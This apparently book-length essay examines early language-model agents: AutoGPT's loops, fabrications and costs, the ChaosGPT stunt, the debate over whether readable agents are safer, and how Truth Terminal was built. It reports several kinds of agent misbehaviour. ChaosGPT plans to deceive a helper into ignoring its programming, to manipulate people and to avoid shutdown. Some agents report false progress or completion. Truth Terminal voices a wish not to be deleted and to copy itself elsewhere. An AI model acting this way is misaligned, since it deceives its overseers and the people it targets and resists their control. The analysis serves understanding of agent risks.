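Repetition was among the most common complaints. In *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, Xiao (2023) cites users who left AutoGPT running overnight and found it still stuck in the same loop. He blamed a shortage of commands and GPT-4's weakness at breaking a problem into parts those commands could handle. The prompts also make repetition more likely, because after a failed action the next prompt is the old one plus an error message, so the most likely reply is often the same as before. In METR's tests, more than half of one agent's failures ended in this kind of repetition. METR had turned off the randomness in the models' replies to make the runs repeatable, and noted that small changes to this setting might affect how often agents got stuck.

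In other runs, the agent got sidetracked. One user, who posted the transcript as *Auto-GPT*, asked for a dinner menu and a shopping list. The agent found an article of recipes and opened it with the question "Which appetizer recipes are easy to prepare and can be made in advance?", though the user hadn't asked for recipes to make in advance. The article didn't answer that question, and the agent couldn't get any further. AutoGPT's command for reading a web page returned an answer to a question the model had written, so a badly chosen question could keep the useful part of the page out of the next prompt.

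The agents invented facts in nearly every kind of test. In *My AI must be high* (2023), Browne asked for ideas for his website and was falsely told that he had become chief executive of a technology company. In Tao of Mac's *Notes from the AutoGPT Frontier* (2023), an agent summarised the top ten items on a web page, but the titles look like guesses at what such a page might contain ("The Future of Remote Work", "The Rise of the Electric Scooter"). One of METR's agents made up the names and email addresses of a company's new employees.

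A chatbot also makes things up, but an agent records the invention and builds on it. In Piltch's website run, AutoGPT planned to upload the files to a server, although he had provided no server login and knew of no command for uploading. Its next thoughts referred to "our successes" with the transfer. AutoGPT was also instructed to work without the user's help, which added to the problem. A human designer would have asked Piltch what his company did, but AutoGPT used stock phrases instead.

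AutoGPT and BabyAGI forgot earlier work for different reasons. AutoGPT lost track of a long run once the record outgrew the context window. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave this as a reason for its tendency to "go off the rails". BabyAGI could forget much sooner because its original execution prompt probably left out earlier results, which would explain why Piltch's tutorials kept starting over. METR's agents lost information when one instance of a model delegated work to another, because the first often left out essential details, such as a password, that the second had no other way of getting.

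The programs were bad at recognising when a task was done. Nakajima seems to have seen BabyAGI's endless supply of new tasks as part of its appeal. He told an interviewer, in an article carried by Fast Company Middle East, that two ChatGPTs in the right arrangement "would just continue to do work after you press Go". AutoGPT had a command for finishing, but the model often used it too early. AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 treated 87% of the household games as complete, and it was right in fewer than one in ten of those. GPT-4 was much better, with 58% complete and 48.5% correct. Activeloop's training course *Exploring the Fascinating World of Autonomous Agents* lists loops and false completion as AutoGPT's main problems in carrying out tasks, but describes its planning as successful.

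### What a run cost

OpenAI charged for every step, whether or not it achieved anything. The version of GPT-4 that most developers used had a context window of about 8,000 tokens. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and each step sends 7,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. At the 2023 prices of $0.03 per thousand tokens sent and $0.06 per thousand received, the bill is:

50 × (7 × $0.03 + 1 × $0.06) = 50 × $0.27 = $13.50

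Xiao assumed longer replies and shorter prompts, and estimated $14.40 for the same 50 steps, which he considered typical of a small task. Both estimates are based on every step filling the context window, so they are closer to a maximum than an average. With AutoGPT's limit of 4,000 tokens, including 1,000 for the reply, 50 steps would cost $7.50.

O'Dell paid less than 20 cents for a couple of hours of use. His agent was almost certainly running mostly on the much cheaper GPT-3.5, though he believed he was using GPT-4. At GPT-4's prices, 20 cents would buy fewer than 7,000 tokens of input and no output. The price difference between the models also explains how Piltch could say a request cost part of a penny while Xiao called the price prohibitive.

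Failed attempts add to the price of a finished task. If each attempt costs $13.50 and one in four succeeds, roughly AutoGPT's rate in the simulated shop, a success costs $54 on average. Someone also has to check each result to find out which attempt succeeded. Xiao pointed out that AutoGPT also couldn't save a successful series of steps for reuse. A user who had paid $14.40 for a Christmas recipe would have to pay it again for a Thanksgiving one.

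### Why small errors ruined long tasks

A simple calculation shows why an agent that seems competent at each step can still fail at most long tasks. Suppose a task has *n* steps, all of them necessary, and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before. The chance of getting every step right is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing a 20-step task and about an 8% chance of completing a 50-step one. At 99% per step, those chances rise to 82% and 61%, so a small gain in reliability at each step makes a large difference over a long task.

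The formula is too pessimistic for an agent that can notice and repair its errors, because it treats every mistake as final. Let *r* be the probability that the agent catches and fixes a mistake before it does any damage. The chance of getting through a step is then:

q = p + (1 − p) × r

If *p* is 95% and *r* is 80%, *q* is 99%, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. The agents of 2023 made some repairs of this kind. O'Dell watched AutoGPT change search engines after a dead end, and METR's agents recovered from some mistakes, especially when the error message was informative.

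But many of their mistakes produced no error message. If a program contains a typing error, it may crash, and the scaffold can put the reason in the next prompt. If a model invents a developer team or researches the wrong person, everything keeps running normally, so *r* was close to zero for those mistakes. The steps also depended on one another, contrary to the formula's assumption. An early invention made later ones more likely, and an agent that had repeated an action three times was likely to repeat it again. Repairs therefore helped most in programming, where some wrong answers produce error messages, and least in open-ended jobs such as running a business.

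### What became of the projects

AutoGPT still became popular, gaining 44,000 GitHub stars in seven days, by Xiao's count, and eventually more than 180,000. A star is a bookmark that any user can add with one click, without installing the program. Stars therefore measure interest in the idea, and probably far fewer people ran AutoGPT regularly. Its makers raised their $12 million in October 2023, about a month before Mialon and colleagues published its score of 22 out of 466. The investors presumably invested because of what agents might become.

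Developers meanwhile moved from agents that would attempt anything to agents for particular jobs, as Activeloop's course describes. AutoGPT similarly became a platform where users connect blocks into a workflow. Users now decide the order of the steps, which was much of what the model had done badly. They can also save a workflow and run it again, which removes Xiao's objection about paying twice for nearly the same recipe. The suggested uses have changed less. IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* lists finding sales leads, planning podcast episodes and debugging a website's code, which are close to the claims of April 2023.

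BabyAGI never became a company. In September 2024 Nakajima moved the original code to an archive on GitHub and gave its name to a new experimental framework, in which an agent writes functions and stores them for later use. He warned that the new framework, like the original, wasn't meant for production use.

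## What did ChaosGPT do, and what did people conclude from it?

On 5 April 2023, six days after Richards uploaded AutoGPT, an anonymous user posted a YouTube video titled "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity". It shows AutoGPT searching the web for weapons, failing to get help from a second model, and writing tweets. A second video, posted within about a week, shows the program trying to win followers on Twitter. There is no evidence that ChaosGPT harmed anyone, but it soon became a common example in arguments about what one person might do with AI.

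### The first video

The user gave AutoGPT the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", according to Outlook Business. Its five goals were to wipe out humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and become immortal. The user also switched on continuous mode, which let the program act without waiting for approval. AutoGPT first displayed its usual warning about this setting, which included the words "at your own risk", The Quint reports.

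Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes what happened next. The model wrote that it should find the most destructive weapons available to humans and plan how to use them. AutoGPT searched Google for "most destructive weapons", and the model used a news article to pick out the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons.

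ChaosGPT had looked up the most powerful weapon, but the steps Vice describes include no plan for starting a war or getting a bomb. Vice read too much into the search when it concluded that the AI believed inciting nuclear war was the easiest way to make humanity extinct.

Later in the video, the model started a GPT-3.5 helper agent to do more research on deadly weapons. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. The main model then wrote a plan to deceive the helper and instruct it to ignore its programming. When this didn't work, the main model went back to searching Google by itself.

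The Tsar Bomba tweet came first, according to Know Your Meme, a reference site about internet culture. It asked what would happen "if I got my hands on one". The second tweet called human beings "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and promised to eliminate them. When Vice first reported on the experiment, the account had these two tweets and 19 followers.

### The second video and the audience

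In the second video, "ChaosGPT: Hidden Message", the model ranked its goals by how achievable they were. Its reasoning, quoted in Harrison Dupré's *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic*, was that destroying humanity might take power and resources it didn't have, global dominance was "inefficient", and causing chaos might be easy but wouldn't bring it closer to its end goal. That left manipulation, for which it wrote a four-step plan: read the comments on its earlier tweets, reply with a tweet promoting its cause, research manipulation techniques, and use social media to win people over.

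AutoGPT's reply template required some self-criticism, so the model's replies included statements that manipulation could backfire, that its methods should be legal, and that it should avoid exposing itself to authorities who might shut it down.

This was a smaller change in strategy than headlines suggested. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* seems to describe the first video, and in its account the model's plan was already to gain power by manipulating people on Twitter.

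ChaosGPT was bad at manipulation. Vice's *AI Tasked With 'Destroying Humanity' Now 'Working on Control Over Humanity'* quotes its plan to use Twitter while concealing its true intentions, but its account then tweeted that "the masses are easily swayed", with hashtags for domination and control. It told one user that humanity was doomed and promised another a reward "under our rule".

The account had about 2,600 followers when Vice wrote its second article and about 10,000 when Harrison Dupré wrote hers. She thought most of them were there to watch, and saw more derision than praise in the comments. Vice reported fewer than 100 likes per tweet, while Know Your Meme counted more than 160 for the first tweet and more than 400 for the second after a week. Vice was probably describing the later tweets, which had less publicity. Twitter suspended the account on about 20 April. Nobody seems to have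 done anything on ChaosGPT's behalf beyond following, liking and replying.

### Who supplied what

The user chose the role and goals, turned on continuous mode, set up the Twitter account and presumably posted the videos. The model wrote the plans and, as far as anyone can tell, the tweets. But the user contributed more to the plans than most reports suggested.

In *ChaosGPT*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, someone posted a list of the goals with an explanation for each. For example, the AI was to see humanity as a threat and find pleasure in chaos. These explanations closely match what the model wrote later.

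| Explanation attached to the goal | Text the model wrote later |
| --- | --- |
| Humanity threatens "the planet's well-being" | People must go "before they cause more harm to our planet" |
| The AI aims to gather "maximum power and resources" | Destroying humanity "might require me to gain more power and resources" |
| The AI will control emotions through "social media and other communication channels" | "Use social media and other communication channels to manipulate people's emotions" |

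The most likely reason for the overlap is that the explanations were part of the prompt, and AutoGPT sent the goals to the model again at every step. If so, the user supplied the supposed motive for killing everyone and the idea of manipulating people through social media. The model added the search for weapons, the attempt to recruit a helper and the reasons for trying manipulation first.

How the tweets reached Twitter is less certain. A copy of AutoGPT's code from later that spring has a command for posting tweets, but the version available on 5 April may not have had one. ChaosGPT was a modified version of AutoGPT, according to the video's description, so the user may have added the command. The user may instead have copied the tweets across by hand.

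Most of the audience probably came from the press. The account had 19 followers before Vice's first article and thousands within about a week. Some people may have found the account through the YouTube video, which had 119,000 views in its first week, but press coverage presumably sent many viewers to the video too.

### Common errors

Many retellings misdescribe the software. The Quint called ChaosGPT an altered version of ChatGPT, and other accounts attribute AutoGPT to OpenAI. Richards made AutoGPT, and its users were ordinary paying customers of OpenAI. IFLScience called AutoGPT a large language model, but it was the scaffold around one. Dataconomy (2023) reported that the goals were hard-coded and couldn't be changed, but the user typed them in at the start and could have chosen different ones.

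Academic accounts have errors too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, describes the project as having bypassed the AI's safety filters. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), a survey of risks from language models, reports that ChaosGPT "circumvented AI's safety barriers" and tried to communicate with other AIs to harm humanity. This is partly true, because OpenAI had trained its models to refuse harmful requests and the main model complied anyway. But the reports describe only a villain's role and a list of goals, with no special technique for getting round the training. The one deliberate attempt to overcome a refusal, with the helper agent, failed. The "other AIs" were that helper, a second conversation with one of OpenAI's models.

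Sources disagree about which model ran ChaosGPT's main loop. The Decoder named GPT-3.5. Users on OpenAI's forum thought it was mostly GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 for the helpers, and Outlook Business described AutoGPT itself as based on GPT-4. The video's description mentions only OpenAI's official API. Vice reported a GPT-3.5 helper, but that doesn't show which model ran the main loop, because AutoGPT usually used the cheaper model for helpers either way. Many people had no access to GPT-4 through the API that April. Either model could have produced the run, so ChaosGPT isn't good evidence of what GPT-4 in particular could or would do.

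### What stopped it?

ChaosGPT had no access to weapons or anything else that could kill people on a large scale. According to The Decoder, it could browse the web, read and save files, talk to other GPT agents and run code. A user on OpenAI's forum pointed out that most critical systems have passwords, and that the AI had no advantage over a typical hacker in getting past them. He thought ChaosGPT was closer to a troll than a hacker.

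But ChaosGPT's poor planning held it back well before its limited tools did. A skilled and malicious person with a web connection, a programming language and a Twitter account could have run a scam or broken into somebody's email. ChaosGPT instead looked up a famous bomb and announced its harmful intentions in public. It had neither the planning ability nor the tools to destroy humanity.

The helper's refusal barely hindered ChaosGPT, since the main model did the research through Google. Twitter's suspension of the account removed the program's only means of affecting anyone outside, but it came two weeks after the first tweets, when the manipulation had already failed. The suspension also could not stop the program from running on someone's computer.

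It isn't clear when the program stopped. Harrison Dupré wrote that the bot was "still kicking" because continuous mode would keep it going until it reached its goal. But the program stopped whenever its user closed it, turned off the computer or ran out of credit with OpenAI. One forum user asked how anyone knew that ChaosGPT was running at all. Its maker may have lost interest, or may have run it only long enough to make the videos. No public evidence settles this or shows that OpenAI closed the account.

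### A warning or a joke?

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside used ChaosGPT as an example of a malicious person creating a rogue AI, meaning one that acts against human interests and outside human control. Their overview treats the episode as a glimpse of the risks from more advanced systems. *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, published by the Center for AI Safety, the research organisation that Hendrycks directs, acknowledged that such agents were at an early stage and repeated their mistakes. Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) called ChaosGPT and similar demonstrations "impotent", but argued that one person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards.

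People who doubt that AI could be dangerous often ask why an AI would want to destroy humanity. In *On AutoGPT*, Mowshowitz wrote that ChaosGPT provided at least a partial answer: "humans are going to tell it to do that". He considered AutoGPT harmless for the time being and was glad that people were experimenting with it early, because he worried about an "agent overhang", in which models become very capable before anyone turns them into agents, and the world then has to deal with powerful agents all at once. If people were going to build agents anyway, he preferred that they start with weak ones, so that everyone had time to notice problems.

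The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, set out the argument about individuals most fully. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published in May 2023, mentions AutoGPT as proof that people can turn language models into goal-driven systems, but doesn't mention ChaosGPT. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human brains are biological machines, so people can in principle build machines that learn as well as humans do.
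2. Such machines would surpass people, because computers can copy themselves, share what they learn and read far faster.
3. Once the method for building a dangerous system is public and the hardware is affordable, many people will be able to build one.
4. A few people want to kill on a huge scale, and what has limited them so far is a lack of means.
5. So one or a few of them could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

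Bengio said that AI was "fortunately not yet" powerful enough for this. He contrasted a rogue AI with a nuclear bomb, which takes huge amounts of money and expertise to build and destroys one city or region. He pointed to how quickly people had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions as evidence that safeguards might not hold.

If many people have the means to attempt a catastrophe, whether one happens depends on how well everyone else can defend themselves. By the time a lone attacker has a very capable AI, governments and companies will presumably have such systems too, and perhaps better ones. Seth Herd's essay *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), written in the first weeks after AutoGPT's release, assumed that defence is harder than attack. A commenter disputed this as a general rule, because in cryptography a sophisticated defender has the advantage over a sophisticated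 attacker. Which side has the advantage may well differ between computer security and, for example, biological weapons, and ChaosGPT provides no evidence about either.

Many people found ChaosGPT funny. On OpenAI's forum, one user called it clickbait, and another was surprised that Twitter had banned such an obvious joke account. A third suggested that ChaosGPT made classic villain mistakes because its model had been trained on text about film and cartoon villains. Vice also called the output an echo of science fiction and social media. This explanation fits the tweets well, but a program that imitates a villain could still do damage if it were competent enough.

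Others on the forum didn't find it funny. One wanted ChaosGPT shut down immediately in case it hacked into a country's nuclear weapons, and now supported a proposed six-month pause in AI development. Under Herd's essay, a commenter wanted the maker prosecuted, and worried that laughing at failed attempts would encourage people to keep trying as the technology improved. Another replied that politicians would be mocked for proposing a law against this until something bad happened. Herd thought that releasing a dangerous agent was probably already illegal, like rolling a boulder down a hill towards people.

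Some observers also suspected that demonstrations made agents look more capable than they were. In a discussion titled *“GPT agents” are cool experiments, but the demos look sort of fake?*, a commenter raised, in order to argue against it, a comparison between this view and the story of an 1895 cinema audience that fled from a film of an approaching train. Under this comparison, people alarmed by ChaosGPT had mistaken a picture of a dangerous agent for a real one. The comparison fits the videos of April 2023, but it leaves open whether later agents would be more capable.

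A reader of Herd's essay found ChaosGPT's planning "laughably bad", worse than he had expected, and took its failure as some evidence that connecting language models in this way wouldn't lead to human-level AI. He allowed that better models or a cleverer arrangement might change this. Herd had predicted that within a year the internet would be full of bots "thinking" and acting. A later commenter noted that this hadn't obviously happened, and Herd agreed that progress had been somewhat slower than he expected. But later agents scored much higher on the GAIA test, which suggests that one weak agent from 2023 was a poor guide to the approach as a whole.

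### Were agents that plan in words safer?

Herd said that being able to read what ChaosGPT was "thinking" about how to kill people gave him his first visceral fear of AI destroying humanity. But he also drew some hope from it, because the same readability might make such agents easier to control. Their goals and reasoning were both in English, so people could state what they wanted and check what the agent was planning. He added that goals could still be misinterpreted, or lost as the agent broke them into smaller tasks.

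The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini turned this idea into a detailed argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They gave AutoGPT and BabyAGI as examples of language agents. They were interested in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

Older methods train a system by giving it a score, and it may learn to raise the score without doing the task. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, but it learned to turn the red block upside down instead. Someone using a language agent can write "put the red blocks on top of the blue blocks", and the model will understand that flipping them doesn't count. The agent also stores its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences, so a person or another program can check them for signs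 of danger.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrated the possible effect with an earlier estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence, the estimate multiplies the probabilities of four further steps, each of which depends on the ones before it.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Large revision | Modest revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones of similar ability | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
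| Some systems encounter inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

Overall, the philosophers thought the risk should fall by about a factor of ten, which lies between the two revisions. The calculation shows how moderate changes at several steps combine into a large one, but the inputs are their own judgments, and AutoGPT's record provides little support for numbers this precise.

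The argument also depends on the written plan reliably showing what the agent is doing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered experiments in which a model's stated reasoning left out what had influenced its answer. They weren't strongly persuaded by these, partly because they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. They also argued that a model inside an agent would find it hard to pursue secret goals, because it isn't told that its output drives an agent's actions. This wasn't true of AutoGPT, whose prompt listed the available commands and told the model to make its own decisions. AutoGPT's written record could also be wrong for more ordinary reasons, as when the agent invented test readers in Piltch's run.

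A critic replying to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, asked how well an agent could plan using only the beliefs it had written down. People also rely on much knowledge that they never put into words. If that kind of knowledge matters, developers will have a reason to let agents reason in other ways. Herd acknowledged in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* that progress might lead to systems whose core processing isn't in natural language. A reader commenting on his first essay had already suggested that it might be more efficient for agents to think in a language of their own. Herd expected the gain to be small enough that developers might keep English, which would also help them find bugs.

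ChaosGPT shows another gap in the argument. Its plans were readable, but its user had turned off the approval step and wanted it to pursue its goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had deliberately set aside catastrophes that people cause on purpose. In *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, Yum (2024) objected that the risks of deliberate and accidental catastrophe are connected, because writing goals in plain English makes it as easy to give an AI a bad goal as a good one. He had in mind criminals, terrorists and hostile states, but also mischievous teenagers, people who are drunk, and well-meaning people who don't realise that a goal is harmful. He concluded that language agents would probably do more harm than good.

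Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, accepted that there might be a trade-off but not Yum's conclusion. Many of the harms on Yum's list, such as greater surveillance, would probably happen whether or not AI became easier to align, so they shouldn't count against easier alignment. The list also left out the catastrophe that alignment is supposed to prevent, in which people lose control of an AI that nobody intended to be harmful. To make his case, Yum would have to show that easier alignment increases the danger from malicious people by more than it reduces the danger from accidents. That seems logically right, but neither philosopher had the evidence to measure either effect.

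In a shorter exchange under *On AutoGPT*, one commenter said such agents were "inherently easy to align", at least on the surface, because users could tell them to make money and also avoid hurting anyone. Another replied that this worked only because companies had put so much effort into training their models to behave well, and that anyone with a downloaded model could fine-tune some of that training away. OpenAI's training made ChaosGPT's helper refuse, but not its main model.

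### From "someone tried" to "someone capable will try"

ChaosGPT shows that someone will soon give a new tool the worst instruction they can think of. The impulse may not be unusual. Another commenter under *On AutoGPT* reported that the most common test on the project's voice chat was "make paperclips", a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI with that goal uses up the whole Earth.

With enough users, such an attempt is almost inevitable. If each of *N* users independently has a small probability *p* of trying something, the chance that at least one of them does is:

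P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If one user in 100,000 would jokingly tell an agent to destroy humanity, the chance that at least one person does it is about 63% among 100,000 users and over 99.9% among a million.

The probability *p* is different for a serious attempt. ChaosGPT's maker gave the program a comic-book role and a public Twitter account, and published its thoughts, which looks much more like an attempt to entertain people than to kill them. If only one user in 100 million would seriously try, the chance of an attempt among a million users falls to about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a stunt is weak evidence of how many people would do the same thing in earnest. AutoGPT was obviously harmless, and some of the people who enjoy telling a harmless program to end the world would presumably stop if they thought it might succeed.

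"Someone capable" could also mean either someone able to build a dangerous system or someone able to run one. Bengio's scenario requires a person with the skills and means to build it, and such people may be rare among those who want to use one. ChaosGPT's maker needed few skills, because Richards had written the scaffold and OpenAI had trained the model. If a future agent is capable enough, its user may need little skill too. A reader of Herd's essay, shocked by the video, wrote that he had been imagining complicated disasters when "some idiot" could set up a ChaosGPT-5 in ten minutes. In that case, even someone who ran the agent as a joke could cause harm by underestimating the software.

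That outcome also requires somebody to make such an agent available without effective safeguards. Another commenter on Herd's essay thought that the first disaster caused by an agent like AutoGPT might be survivable, because OpenAI could cut off its access to the model. No company could do this to an agent running on an open-weight model. ChaosGPT depended on OpenAI for every plan and tweet it wrote, so OpenAI could have ended the run at any time. Under those conditions, the run was a test of what people will ask an agent to do.

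## How was Truth Terminal made, and who chose its words?

ChaosGPT got its character from a few lines that its user typed into AutoGPT. Andy Ayrey instead trained Truth Terminal's character into the model, so the bot didn't need a prompt to supply it. The work took him several months in 2024, and a coding error shaped much of the result.

### Two Claudes and an imaginary computer

Ayrey began with Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. According to Pirate Wires, he would start a conversation about topics such as consciousness and gently push the model to go deeper, and its replies became steadily stranger. To free up his evenings, he wrote a program that let two copies of Claude talk to each other instead. On 19 March he put the results on a website called Infinite Backrooms.

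Know Your Meme's *Claude Backrooms* describes a set-up with two copies of Claude. The first pretended to be a command line, where a user types instructions and reads the computer's answers, and the second typed the commands. The first copy's prompt came from an X user called karan4d, who had posted it four days earlier. There was no real computer, so if the second copy asked for a list of files, the first made some up, and the second could then ask to open one. In a log from an imitation of the project, the typing model opens a file called `readme.txt`, and the other model invents a welcome message about thoughts shaping reality.

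A human message came first, although people often describe the two Claudes as having been left alone. In an early conversation that Know Your Meme reproduces, the message made routine topics unlikely. It told Claude that another copy had found the experience "quite expansive and illuminating" and invited it to explore the boundaries of its cognition. It also promised that a person would guide the conversation, and offered Ctrl-C, the keystroke that interrupts a program, as a way to stop "if things get too intense".

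On each turn, a model received everything the two had written so far and treated its partner's last message as if a user had typed it. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?* reports that two models talking without particular instructions usually elaborate on the same thing over and over, in increasingly grand language. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, attributes this to a slight bias that grows because each reply builds on the last. If every reply exaggerated some tendency by 10%, after 50 replies it would be about 117 times as strong (1.1⁵⁰). Real conversations don't compound this neatly, but the example shows how a bias too small to notice in one answer could dominate a long exchange.

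This explains why the Claudes went to extremes better than it explains which extreme they reached. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that about a third of some 9,000 conversations converged on ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In *Claude Finds God*, Bowman and Fish describe similar results from their own experiments at Anthropic, where pairs of Claudes drifted into gratitude and spiritual bliss by default. But Bowman found the doom-laden prophecies and computer-terminal style he had seen in Backrooms transcripts online "very hard to reproduce", even with prompts meant to bring them out. This isn't a clean test, because he didn't copy the online prompts exactly and the experiments concentrated on later models than Claude 3 Opus. Still, it suggests that the weirdest Backrooms material depended a lot on the opening prompts, on people's choice of which transcripts to share, or on both.

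### A religion and a paper

In one conversation the two Claudes invented a religion about "goatse", a photograph of a naked man stretching his anus that became notorious through a shock website in 1999. Their "Goatse Gospel" presented looking at the picture as a path to spiritual insight. One line reads "The profane is the sacred, the sacred profane." Ayrey told Pirate Wires that it made sense to him as soon as he saw it, and called it "quite a sticky meme", meaning one that people would remember and pass on.

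The site held just over 200 conversations when Know Your Meme described it, apparently in early April, and Ayrey published a paper about the religion on 20 April. The goatse conversation was therefore probably one of a few hundred, and it became important because he picked it out.

The paper, "When AIs Play God(se): The Emergent Heresies of LLMtheism", was a joke that also made a serious argument. Blockworks notes that it came from the "Department of Divine Shitposting" at the "University of Unbridled Speculation". (A shitpost is a deliberately silly or provocative post.) Ayrey drafted it with Claude Opus, according to Unchained's *GOAT How AI Agents Talking Turned Into a 268 Million Memecoin Religion*. Much of it was in the style of the religion it described, and it ended "This too is Goatse. This too is God." It argued that language models could combine and mutate ideas in ways not limited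 by human habits of thought, and it called the belief systems they produce "LLMtheisms".

Ayrey chose the meme, wrote this paper about it with Claude's help, and later included the paper in the text he used to train Truth Terminal. In a post from 21 October 2024, quoted in IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, he said the meme had been "ensouled" into a language model through his "writing a shitpost of a research paper". A widely shared post, reproduced by Ettinger in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become…*, claimed that two AIs had created a meme and that another AI then "discovered it, got obsessed". Truth Terminal did not discover the meme, because Ayrey had trained it on the paper.

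### How an error became a personality

Ayrey next wanted to make an AI clone of himself that could keep talking to Claude for ever. He planned to fine-tune a model on his own conversations so that it learned to write his side of them. But he told Pirate Wires that he "fucked up the code". The program that selected the training examples took far too many from moments when he had made Claude refuse, such as by asking for goatse memes featuring the Minions, and these exchanges made up most of the clone's training text.

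In fine-tuning, a program repeatedly gives the model part of a passage and adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. A type of passage that appears more often therefore has more influence. Suppose a fraction *r* of someone's exchanges ended in refusals, and a mistake in the code made each of those appear *w* times while every other exchange appeared once. The share of refusals in the training text would be:

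share = rw / (rw + 1 − r)

If 5% of the exchanges were refusals and each refusal appeared 50 times, refusals would make up 2.5 / (2.5 + 0.95), or about 72%, of the text. These figures are invented, since Ayrey hasn't said how large his error was. But with an error of that size, a model could learn mostly from a person's occasional bad behaviour even if he was curious and polite in 95% of his conversations.

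Because the clone was learning Ayrey's part, the error taught it to provoke rather than to refuse. Ayrey had hoped it would have his curiosity and self-reflection, but Pirate Wires describes the result as a nihilistic, attention-seeking teenage version of him, from the days when he trolled other players in World of Warcraft. If the Minions request was typical, the error probably also gave the model more goatse material than the paper alone did.

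A small set of text can have such a large effect because the model can already write in many voices. Meta had trained Llama on text by enormous numbers of people, so it could continue a passage as a lawyer, a poet or a rude teenager, depending on the prompt. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of text makes one of these voices much more likely whatever the prompt is. Llama could already write like an internet troll, so Ayrey only had to make it do so nearly all the time.

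The same process probably explains some of the model's more alarming output. Ayrey told Agnew that when he first turned it on, it wrote that it didn't want to be deleted and felt sad that he would turn it off after playing with it. Pirate Wires reports that it also expressed a wish to get itself onto other computers. Ayrey had spent months discussing consciousness and self-awareness with Claude, and Llama's original training text would have included plenty of science fiction about machines that want to escape. A model trained on both could write such lines without any wish to survive.

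Ayrey didn't think he had created a person. He compared the model to a toddler that talks like a teenage boy, and warned that people who argue with chatbots forget that they are "speaking to a mirror of sorts". But he also said it had persuaded him, through its humour, to act on its behalf. In a podcast interview he said he had decided to play a gullible researcher whom the model manipulates into doing what it wants. He then put it in chatrooms with other bots, let it read its old conversations, and gave it ways to make images and play video games.

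### Which model, how much text and when?

Published accounts disagree about four basic facts, and the evidence settles two of them.

The first is whether Ayrey fine-tuned Claude as well as Llama. A detailed reconstruction on an AI safety forum said that he had trained Claude Opus on text from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive humour. According to an attached correction, he only prompted Claude, partly with help from other copies of Claude. The correction is almost certainly right, because Pirate Wires and Know Your Meme both describe prompts, and Anthropic has never released Opus's parameters for people to download and alter. Agnew's introduction mentions a "modified version" of Claude, which probably refers to the same prompting.

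The amount of training text is less certain. The reconstruction describes about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations plus the paper, while Ayrey told Agnew that he used "maybe 500 megabytes". At about six bytes per word, 500 megabytes of plain English is more than 80 million words, or over 160,000 for each of 500 conversations. That is more than Claude 3 Opus could fit in its context window. The two figures could describe the same data only if the file contained many duplicates, which Ayrey's sampling error might have produced. It seems more likely that someone misremembered megabytes as conversations. Ayrey's figure is first-hand, though his "maybe" suggests it's rough.

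Blockworks reports that Truth Terminal's X account started in June, while Pirate Wires says July. The account's posts show that it was June. X encodes the time of posting in each post's identification number, and the number of one early post corresponds to the morning of 17 June, Greenwich time. The bot became well known in July, which may be why people remember that month as the start.

The June date also means that the original model can't have been Llama 3.1, as several accounts say, because Meta didn't release that until 23 July, five weeks after the bot began posting. Ayrey must have started with an earlier 70-billion-parameter Llama, most likely Llama 3, which came out in April. He may have moved to Llama 3.1 later. Ettinger reports that when Andreessen offered the bot a grant in July, its list of needs included $10,000 to $15,000 for fine-tuning, so a new version was at least under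 discussion. If Ayrey did change models, the Truth Terminal of October was a slightly different program from the one that attracted Andreessen.

### A terminal that could post

The Backrooms had taught Ayrey that models write freely when they believe they are using a computer, or at least when the text in front of them looks like a computer screen. He gave Truth Terminal a similar screen, except that one of its commands was connected to something real. To post on X, the model wrote a line such as:

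```
twitter post "This is my tweet"
```

Truth Terminal used the same agent loop as AutoGPT, but with fewer tools. The text inside the quotation marks became a candidate post. The model could also read other users' replies and its own earlier posts, which went into its context window.

A log that Ayrey published shows part of the prompt, including an example of the posting command, a warning in capital letters that the model sometimes gets stuck on one thread of thought, and a reminder always to go back to Twitter. The next post in the log appears to turn the warning into a joke. It describes a dream of being a machine-learning model that kept repeating the same thoughts, and ends with the model declaring itself "very grateful to be human".

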